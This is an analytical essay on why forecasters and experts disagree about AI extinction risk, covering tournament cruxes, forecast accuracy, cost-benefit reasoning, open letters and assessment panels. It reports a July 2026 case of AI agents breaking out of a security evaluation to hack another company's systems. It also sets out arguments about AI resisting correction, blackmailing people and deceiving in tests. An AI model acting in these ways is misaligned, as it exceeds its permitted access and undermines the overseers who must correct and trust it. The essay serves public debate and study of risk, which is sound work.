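One of the questions, whether AI would be responsible for solving any of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, has already been answered. The list comprised the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved Hilbert problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The concerned group's median forecast was 10% and the sceptical group's was 20%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem that its AI agents had found (Live Science, September 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert and a Millennium problem, followed in November.

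According to their own forecasts, this should barely affect either group. The median sceptic had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20% and about 24%, so a solution would, if anything, slightly reassure them. But people don't always change their minds as they predict. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI.

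Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability was 30%, and the sceptical group's was 5%. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the limits of a security evaluation and broke into another company's computers. METR (August 2026) investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The hacking seems to meet the power-seeking part of the condition. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, but a temporary pause isn't clearly an attempt to disable a system. If developers did try to disable or destroy such a system, the two groups would move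 further apart on the risk from AI, with median estimates of 30% for the concerned group and 0.2% for the sceptical group.

The July episode is also relevant to the evaluator crux but doesn't settle it. The crux requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, including planning how to copy themselves, under realistic conditions. METR instead investigated what the agents had done and why.

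The report gives the 11 sceptics aliases, so it is hard to tell whether any of them has since changed their mind. The clearest recent change of view on public record is about the speed of AI progress rather than its danger. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. The superforecasters the institute still surveys have also slightly raised their rating of AI's importance. Neither change shows that a sceptic now considers extinction likely.

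### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups came closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. So the sceptics' low estimates of risk didn't come from doubting that AI would become powerful.

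The organisers then asked about a cluster of severe harms from AI. It included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. These were the median estimates:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

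The sceptical column totals more than 30% because medians of separate questions don't have to add up. Even so, the concerned group placed most of the danger it foresaw in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

The two groups agree less than their 30% and 40% estimates suggest, because those estimates combine extinction with very unhappy survival, and the groups had different outcomes in mind. The concerned group's median chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For a severe fall in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% compared with 2%. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting as far ahead as the year 3000. Still, someone who sees a 30% chance of severe harm from a technology is hardly dismissing it. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and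 forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

If both sides expect powerful AI this century, they must disagree about what happens afterwards. The organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. The sceptics reasoned that a few difficult tasks can keep humans necessary for a long time, as self-driving cars suggest, and that machines may take much longer to master physical work than mental work. They also thought society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

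The groups also disagreed about whether advanced AI would develop goals that lead it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well governments would respond. These questions are harder to settle by 2030 than whether AI can do a particular task, which helps explain why the near-term cruxes did so poorly.

### What each side assumes will happen by default

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the two groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so sudden extinction would need an unusual series of failures. Concerned participants started from the observation that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and thought humans would be in similar danger once AI was much more capable than them.

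One concerned participant, whom the report calls Teshi, explained how this affects the arithmetic. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned person does the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, each with a 70% chance, the product is about 17%. The sceptic therefore puts the chance of extinction at about 17%, while the concerned person puts it at about 83%, because their 17% is the chance of survival.

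Both calculations can mislead because the items on each list aren't independent. A company that fails to notice its AI deceiving it will probably also be slow to shut the AI down. Successes may also occur together. Each side's assumption about which outcome is normal matters more than the multiplication, and no forecasting question tests that assumption directly.

The groups' choice of experts also supports this explanation. The most informative near-term question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Most sceptics said such a change wouldn't affect their views. Each side expected experts it already trusted to notice important evidence, and had less confidence in the other side's.

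It is less certain that the groups differ in their general way of thinking. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that nobody knew whether concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they did so only for AI, they might be open to a charge of special pleading. Another commenter suggested that the difference came from the groups' positions in the debate. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will occur, usually in several steps.

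A third commenter accepted that but thought it didn't help the concerned side much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. On this view, if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough. Their records are a good reason to take them seriously, but success on short-range questions is much weaker evidence that they can forecast a technology without close precedents over 77 years.

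### Tools and agents

Field found a similar divide among the 111 AI experts in the 2025 survey. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

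These are tendencies rather than two camps. Most experts agreed that researchers should be concerned, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, so many must have held a mixture of views.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, and found that those who knew them less well worried less. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and at least 37% had heard of it. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

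Some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, as Field suggests, but the survey can't show this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and working in the field leads to both reading and worry. Only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, so the ten or so safety researchers in the sample could make up almost half of them.

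The same reasoning could support the opposite conclusion. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could say, with about as much justification, that they worry because they don't understand how real systems work.

Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly giving participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and one was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had about the same effect as the article. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the survey could have detected only large effects, and five minutes of reading is very different from knowing a field. The 2023 project is better evidence. Its sceptics studied the arguments for much longer and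 still disagreed, so lack of knowledge can't explain their disagreement, though it may explain the low estimates of some other researchers.

### The sceptical case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named one version of the sceptical view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects depended on how quickly people and institutions adopted them. In this view, a laboratory breakthrough changes little until companies redesign their work around it, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

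This argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, because an AI can solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for a century and still have no control over a power station or an army. It would gain that control only if people handed it over in many separate places, and accidents along the way would give them reasons to stop. A hostile AI would also face other AI systems with their own reasons to resist it. Violence and deception use resources and carry risks, and an AI indifferent to people has no obvious reason to kill all of them. Sceptics in the 2023 project accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but thought theory had shown only that this was possible, not that it was likely. Several also expected AI trained on human writing to absorb human values.

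The July 2026 incident is a problem for this case, because the agents got into computers that nobody had meant them to access. A sceptic can reply that people noticed, investigated and tightened the rules, as the sceptic would expect. That reply is reasonable as long as early failures stay small enough to learn from.

### The concerned case

People who are concerned about AI argue that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals more capably than people do, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure those goals are the intended ones. Having more resources and not being switched off would help with almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reasons to resist correction, and might wipe people out as a side effect of using the resources they depend on. This argument doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

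Slow adoption may not help much, because an AI can pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it, and companies and governments gain from handing over control before their rivals do. Careful developers can't solve the problem alone either. One concerned participant, called Stella in the report, argued that someone will eventually build a highly capable system with an open-ended goal, and that systems kept safe by strict limits on what they can do may be unable to stop it.

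The weakest step is the claim that dangerous goals are likely, not just possible. AI models sometimes deceive and cheat in tests, but it still takes a good deal of theory to conclude from this that a system would kill everyone. Those who are concerned can answer that direct proof might arrive only with a system too capable to stop. That makes waiting for proof a bad policy, but it doesn't show how likely dangerous goals are.

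*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, argues that a danger as large as an AI catastrophe should be taken seriously even if its probability is low. It criticises a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed such fears as fearmongering. Many sceptics in the project agreed that the bar should be low. One wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the sceptical group broadly considered even a risk of 0.1% to 1% frighteningly high. Another told the organisers that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

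## Are the probabilities good enough to act on?

If a 1% risk and a 25% risk call for different policies, policymakers need a way to tell whose estimate to believe. The obvious way is to check whose past forecasts were right.

### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, on subjects such as AI tests, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone at the tournament's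 third percentile.

Individual participants were nevertheless less accurate than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Political experts also predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-term study that Grace and colleagues cited in the paper on their 2016 survey.

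Both groups were much too low on AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

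The experts were less wrong, but this is only weak evidence for their higher estimates of extinction risk. All four results reflect language models improving faster than expected, so they amount to little more than one observation. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the real price was $7.50.

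Other contests showed the same pattern on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes one that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Progress on the MATH benchmark was at the far upper end of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers adjusted by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the past 18 months. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

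It is unclear how much to read into these misses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives two interpretations. The first is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so a run of low forecasts could be one mistake repeated across many forecasts, and progress might yet fall back to what forecasters expected. The second is that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts slightly, may work badly for AI. Either way, underestimating how fast AI improves does not mean misjudging how dangerous it is. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 project expected very capable AI this century and still put the chance of extinction far below 1%.

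### Accuracy and alarm

The institute had hoped that scores on short-run questions would help it judge the long-run forecasts. If, for example, the most accurate quarter of participants had put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the least accurate quarter at 10%, forecasting skill would seem to go with low estimates, and it would be sensible to give those estimates more weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores don't help in deciding whose extinction estimate to prefer.

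This doesn't mean that the two sides are equally close to the truth. With only 38 questions, many of them tied to the same few trends, the institute could also have missed a modest link. But even a strong link wouldn't have shown which side is right, because we would still have to assume that people who are good at predicting hydrogen prices are also good at predicting human extinction.

A survey of a more worried group had the same problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. They did well on most tests of AI ability. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on revenue, forecasting a combined annualised $16 billion for three leading AI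 companies when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. So people who are worried about catastrophe can still forecast well. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't distinguish the two groups.

Another possible test is how well participants predicted one another's answers. The tournament's organisers asked them to do this on the theory that doing it well requires understanding the other side. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

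People with unusual views may do badly on this test simply because most of us assume that others think roughly as we do. A participant who puts extinction at 1% and assumes that others agree will be nearly right, while one who puts it at 30% and assumes the same will be badly wrong, regardless of who understands the arguments better. The result may therefore support the sceptics less than it seems to.

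Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Their own forecasts were extreme over long periods but not short ones. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when there is little chance of being proved wrong. It also fits people who have thought about a danger and concluded that it is decades away.

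### The case against using the numbers

If track records can't identify the best estimate, a government might instead judge the reasoning behind each one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters can't adequately justify their estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. The extinction of a species by its own inventions has no such class. People have suggested using the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these tells us much about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give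 a tiny risk, but only for today's AI, not for the systems people fear.

A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, yet scientists can estimate the chance. Records of thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy grows, and scientists extend that relationship to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, theorists have estimated the computing power needed to match a brain, but these estimates don't show whether people could control the result. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants gave for their forecasts and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

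Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that a forecaster can be excellent on ordinary questions and hopeless on rare ones without anybody noticing. Suppose forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. G will give 1% to a one-in-a-million danger, which is ten thousand times too high. But if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this affects only one forecast in a hundred, and the penalty is tiny each time the event fails to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could expect, with 95% confidence, to see F ahead under a common scoring rule. That rule also gives an infinite penalty for forecasting 0% on an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to lean towards a higher number.

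The figure of a hundred million assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. About a thousand would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Researchers could therefore ask many questions about rare events to identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates, but they would still have to assume that the forecaster has the same habit when forecasting AI risk.

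Narayanan and Kapoor's concern is partly about legitimacy. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them. But they think a government that forbids people to publish AI models, for example, owes those people a reason, and that a number without a method behind it isn't one. They also say that policymakers who must use the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have done better than specialists in the past. The scores published a year later don't support that advice.

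Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of error is also one-sided. They discuss why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but set aside why forecasters might understate it, arguing that those who want to restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule is reasonable for a court but works less well for a danger that might be irreversible, since waiting for proof would also harm people if the danger is real. One reader of the essay noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about AI catastrophe.

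### Guesses that nobody writes down

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies to such critics that governments can't avoid guessing, because both regulating a technology and letting it spread quickly are bets on how much harm it will do. She argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of the official who has to decide. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that written probabilities let people check who has been right about AI progress.

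Grace is right that doing nothing is also a bet, but that doesn't mean a survey median improves the bet. Grace's claim is modest. The FAQ says that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response to the forecasts than acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. The two positions can lead to the same research budget, but they differ on expensive measures that make sense only if the danger is real.

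How accurate a probability needs to be depends on how people use it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses. Weighing the costs and benefits of a measure requires an accurate probability, but deciding which of two dangers to tackle first requires only knowing which is more probable. For different organisations to work together, it may be enough that they all accept an upper or lower limit on the probability, even an extreme one.

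By this standard, the AI estimates are already usable for some purposes, such as ranking priorities. The tournament superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, yet both groups gave AI the largest share of extra money and researchers.

Rowe and Beard also think people are wrong to dismiss a risk because its estimated probability spans a wide range. One study put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia somewhere from 0.001% to 7%. Because the chance could be as high as 7%, this risk deserves more attention than dangers known to be small. But ignorance makes ranges wide, so if a high upper limit were enough, the least understood danger would always come first. Someone still has to judge whether the top of the range is plausible. Rowe and Beard also warn that an overconfident number can do more harm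 than none, and that people often reuse a figure meant to draw attention to a problem as if it were a measurement.

### Thirty million or 240 million

Cost-benefit analysis is the most demanding of these uses, and the dispute over numbers can affect its results. In a world of about eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the AI experts' 3% to 240 million. These figures are averages over many possible futures, in nearly all of which AI does not cause extinction.

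The table shows the cost of preventing one expected death with a cheap policy and with a very expensive one, assuming each cuts the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is. The last row uses the answer college graduates gave when the institute asked them for odds.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Expected deaths | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented, $100 billion policy | Cost per death prevented, $100 trillion policy |
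|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 million | 24 million | $4,200 | $4.2 million |
| 0.38% | 30 million | 3 million | $33,000 | $33 million |
| 1 in 30 million | 270 | 27 | $3.75 billion | $3.75 trillion |

American regulators commonly accept a cost of around $10 million to prevent a death. By that standard, the $100 billion policy is well worth its cost on both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates, but the $100 trillion policy, which would cost close to a year of the world's economic output, is worth it only on the experts' estimates. The gap between the two groups therefore matters for the more expensive policy, though many people, including some sceptics, conclude from the cheaper one that it doesn't matter for action.

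The assumption that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth affects the result of these calculations as much as the risk itself does, and nobody has measured that reduction. It can't be worked out from an estimate of the total risk alone. Rowe and Beard note that such estimates generally assume people will try about as hard to prevent the disaster as they do now, so a frightening forecast can turn out wrong because it spurs people to act.

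Critics' stronger objection is that this reasoning could justify any sacrifice to prevent a large enough disaster. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the losses from extinction. If that is ten quadrillion people, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million expected lives. That policy would outrank nearly everything else a government could do, even though no one can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in heaven or hell makes it rational to believe in God.

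The table counts only people alive today, and 0.38% is about 1 in 260, so it doesn't depend on such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor still object. Even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but they see no method behind the 1%. If the true probability could just as well be 1 in 30 million, the $100 billion is wasted.

But doubt about a number is rarely a reason to treat it as zero. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the AI experts are right, and otherwise no risk, should still put the risk at 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' figure. To put it much lower, they would have to be very confident that the experts are wrong, and the critics themselves argue that nobody has grounds for confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that the one in ten is also invented. Still, I find it hard to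 see how a government could decide without some such judgment, though it needn't be written as a percentage.

A single mean also misleads when the possible values differ by factors of ten or more, Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and otherwise thinks it is 30% has a mean estimate of about 3%, the same as someone who is certain of 3%, so both should expect about 240 million deaths. But research that reveals which case is real before anyone spends $100 trillion could be worth a great deal to the first person and would be worth nothing to the second.

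### What nearer and conditional forecasts can repair

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Many such forecasts can be checked soon, so forecasters can build up a record. The terms need careful definition, however. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it was of little use for policy.

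Forecasts of this kind can show a government that its assumptions about the pace of AI are out of date, as the mathematics results did. They can't yet settle whose estimate of extinction risk is right, because the tournament's scores showed no link between accuracy on such forecasts and estimates of that risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular forecasting contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem.

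Conditional forecasts, such as the expert panel's separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, let a government update its estimate of the risk as it learns which scenario is coming true, although only the forecast for the scenario that happens can be scored.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as statements about cause. Forecasters might put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if governments pass strict AI laws by 2030 and 2% if they don't, yet the laws could still reduce the risk. Governments may be more likely to pass them after a serious accident, and a world with serious accidents is more dangerous to begin with. Astral Codex Ten suggests adding other relevant conditions, such as whether an accident has happened, and comparing cases that differ only in the law. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but not for software.

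AI forecasters may soon be good enough to try. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically level with superforecasters on short-range questions, although the most recent human forecasts were from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that chance could explain. An AI system could also answer the thousand rare-event questions needed to expose a forecaster like G.

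So far, though, the systems share the human weaknesses that matter most here. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. About a year earlier, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now trying out a clone of the strategy game Civilization, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

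The tournament's next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential early book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to check again whether people whose five-to-eight-year forecasts were right hold different views about extinction from those whose forecasts were wrong.

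## Can signed statements and assessment reports say what the field agrees on?

Nobody can score the tournament's next large group of forecasts until 2030, and officials who need advice sooner may want something firmer than a survey median. They can turn to texts that many experts have endorsed, either short signed statements or assessment reports.

### Sentences written for signing

The signers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The organisers kept it short because experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The online announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* says they also hoped to make the subject more acceptable in public debate. The sentence doesn't commit signers to a probability,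 a date or a policy, so someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign.

Its critics had different objections. According to OKDIARIO's *Preocupación entre los científicos*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed apocalyptic accounts of AI as exaggerated, while Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues argued that other harms were more urgent.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a more demanding statement. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outsmart people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers at the launch. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety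 Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000, and the institute later listed 134,015.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the best-known early signers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry. The list includes no head of a leading AI company, although three such heads had signed the 2023 sentence. The proposed ban also depends on someone judging when scientists have reached a consensus, and the statement does not specify who would do so or how.

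In July 2026 staff at the AI companies issued their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that progress deliberately, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

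Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement and Meta declined to comment.

Signers did not necessarily agree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments that signers left beside their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

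The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's broad support partly to what the drafters left out. They asked for preparation instead of action, avoided words such as "pause", and did not spell out the full extent of the danger. These choices let people with very different views of the risk sign the same text, so the signatures reveal little about how large the signers think the risk is.

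### What a signature count leaves out

Suppose 1,000 researchers sign a letter. They could be half of the 2,000 who agree with it, or one in fifty of the 50,000 who agree. The number of signatures is the same either way, so it isn't enough to work out how common the opinion is. For that, we would need to know how many people saw the letter and could have signed it, and why some of them didn't.

A petition records only agreement. People who think the letter is wrong are missing from the list, as are those who never saw it, dislike one phrase or fear their employer. This problem is less severe in surveys. AI Impacts, for example, knows how many people it invited, and its respondents could answer 0%.

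Only employees of certain companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so the share of eligible people who signed is easier to estimate than for most petitions. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading companies, in a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Even if her guess is right, nobody knows how many of those who didn't sign objected, and many of them presumably work in jobs such as sales or accounting.

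The employers' attitude also affects what a signature means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing a text that your employer helped write takes less courage than signing one it opposes. The companies may also want a coordinated slowdown for their own reasons, since each fears that rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone.

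Even when the number of people who could have signed a letter is known, the share who signed may not show how many agree with it. On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, called the pace of AI development an emergency in a letter to the society, and the number of signers later rose to almost 200 researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*. The society has roughly 1,800 fellows and foreign members, so the original 42 were about 2% of them. But most fellows work in fields far from AI, and the letter, which mathematicians organised, may not have reached them.

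The mathematicians were well qualified to judge their claim that AI now matches the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. They went on to argue that AI is probably as strong in areas such as cybersecurity and the development of biological agents. That may be true, but their expertise is less relevant to it.

Lists of signatures are better at refuting sweeping claims than at showing what the field agrees on. The 2023 list disproved the idea that no serious AI scientist feared extinction, though a single well-chosen name would have been enough. Colleagues can also learn one another's views from the signatures. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote that he signed the 2026 statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

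### Panels that write reports

An assessment panel has a fixed membership, so readers can look up who took part and who appointed them. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report to inform the 2025 summit in Paris. Bengio led the 96 experts who produced the first edition, published on 29 January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026).

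Governments are involved mainly through an advisory panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel advises Bengio but provides "technical feedback only", according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), and the writers decide what goes in the report.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report described experts' disagreement about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. The summary doesn't give the size of each group, so readers can't tell which view is most common. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether current safeguards would work for more capable systems. They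 concluded that such gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

The United Nations has set up a permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Russia, China and many European countries in favour. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

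The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy, and it excludes military uses of AI. Readers who think autonomous weapons or an arms race is the most likely route to catastrophe will therefore find little about that risk in the panel's work.

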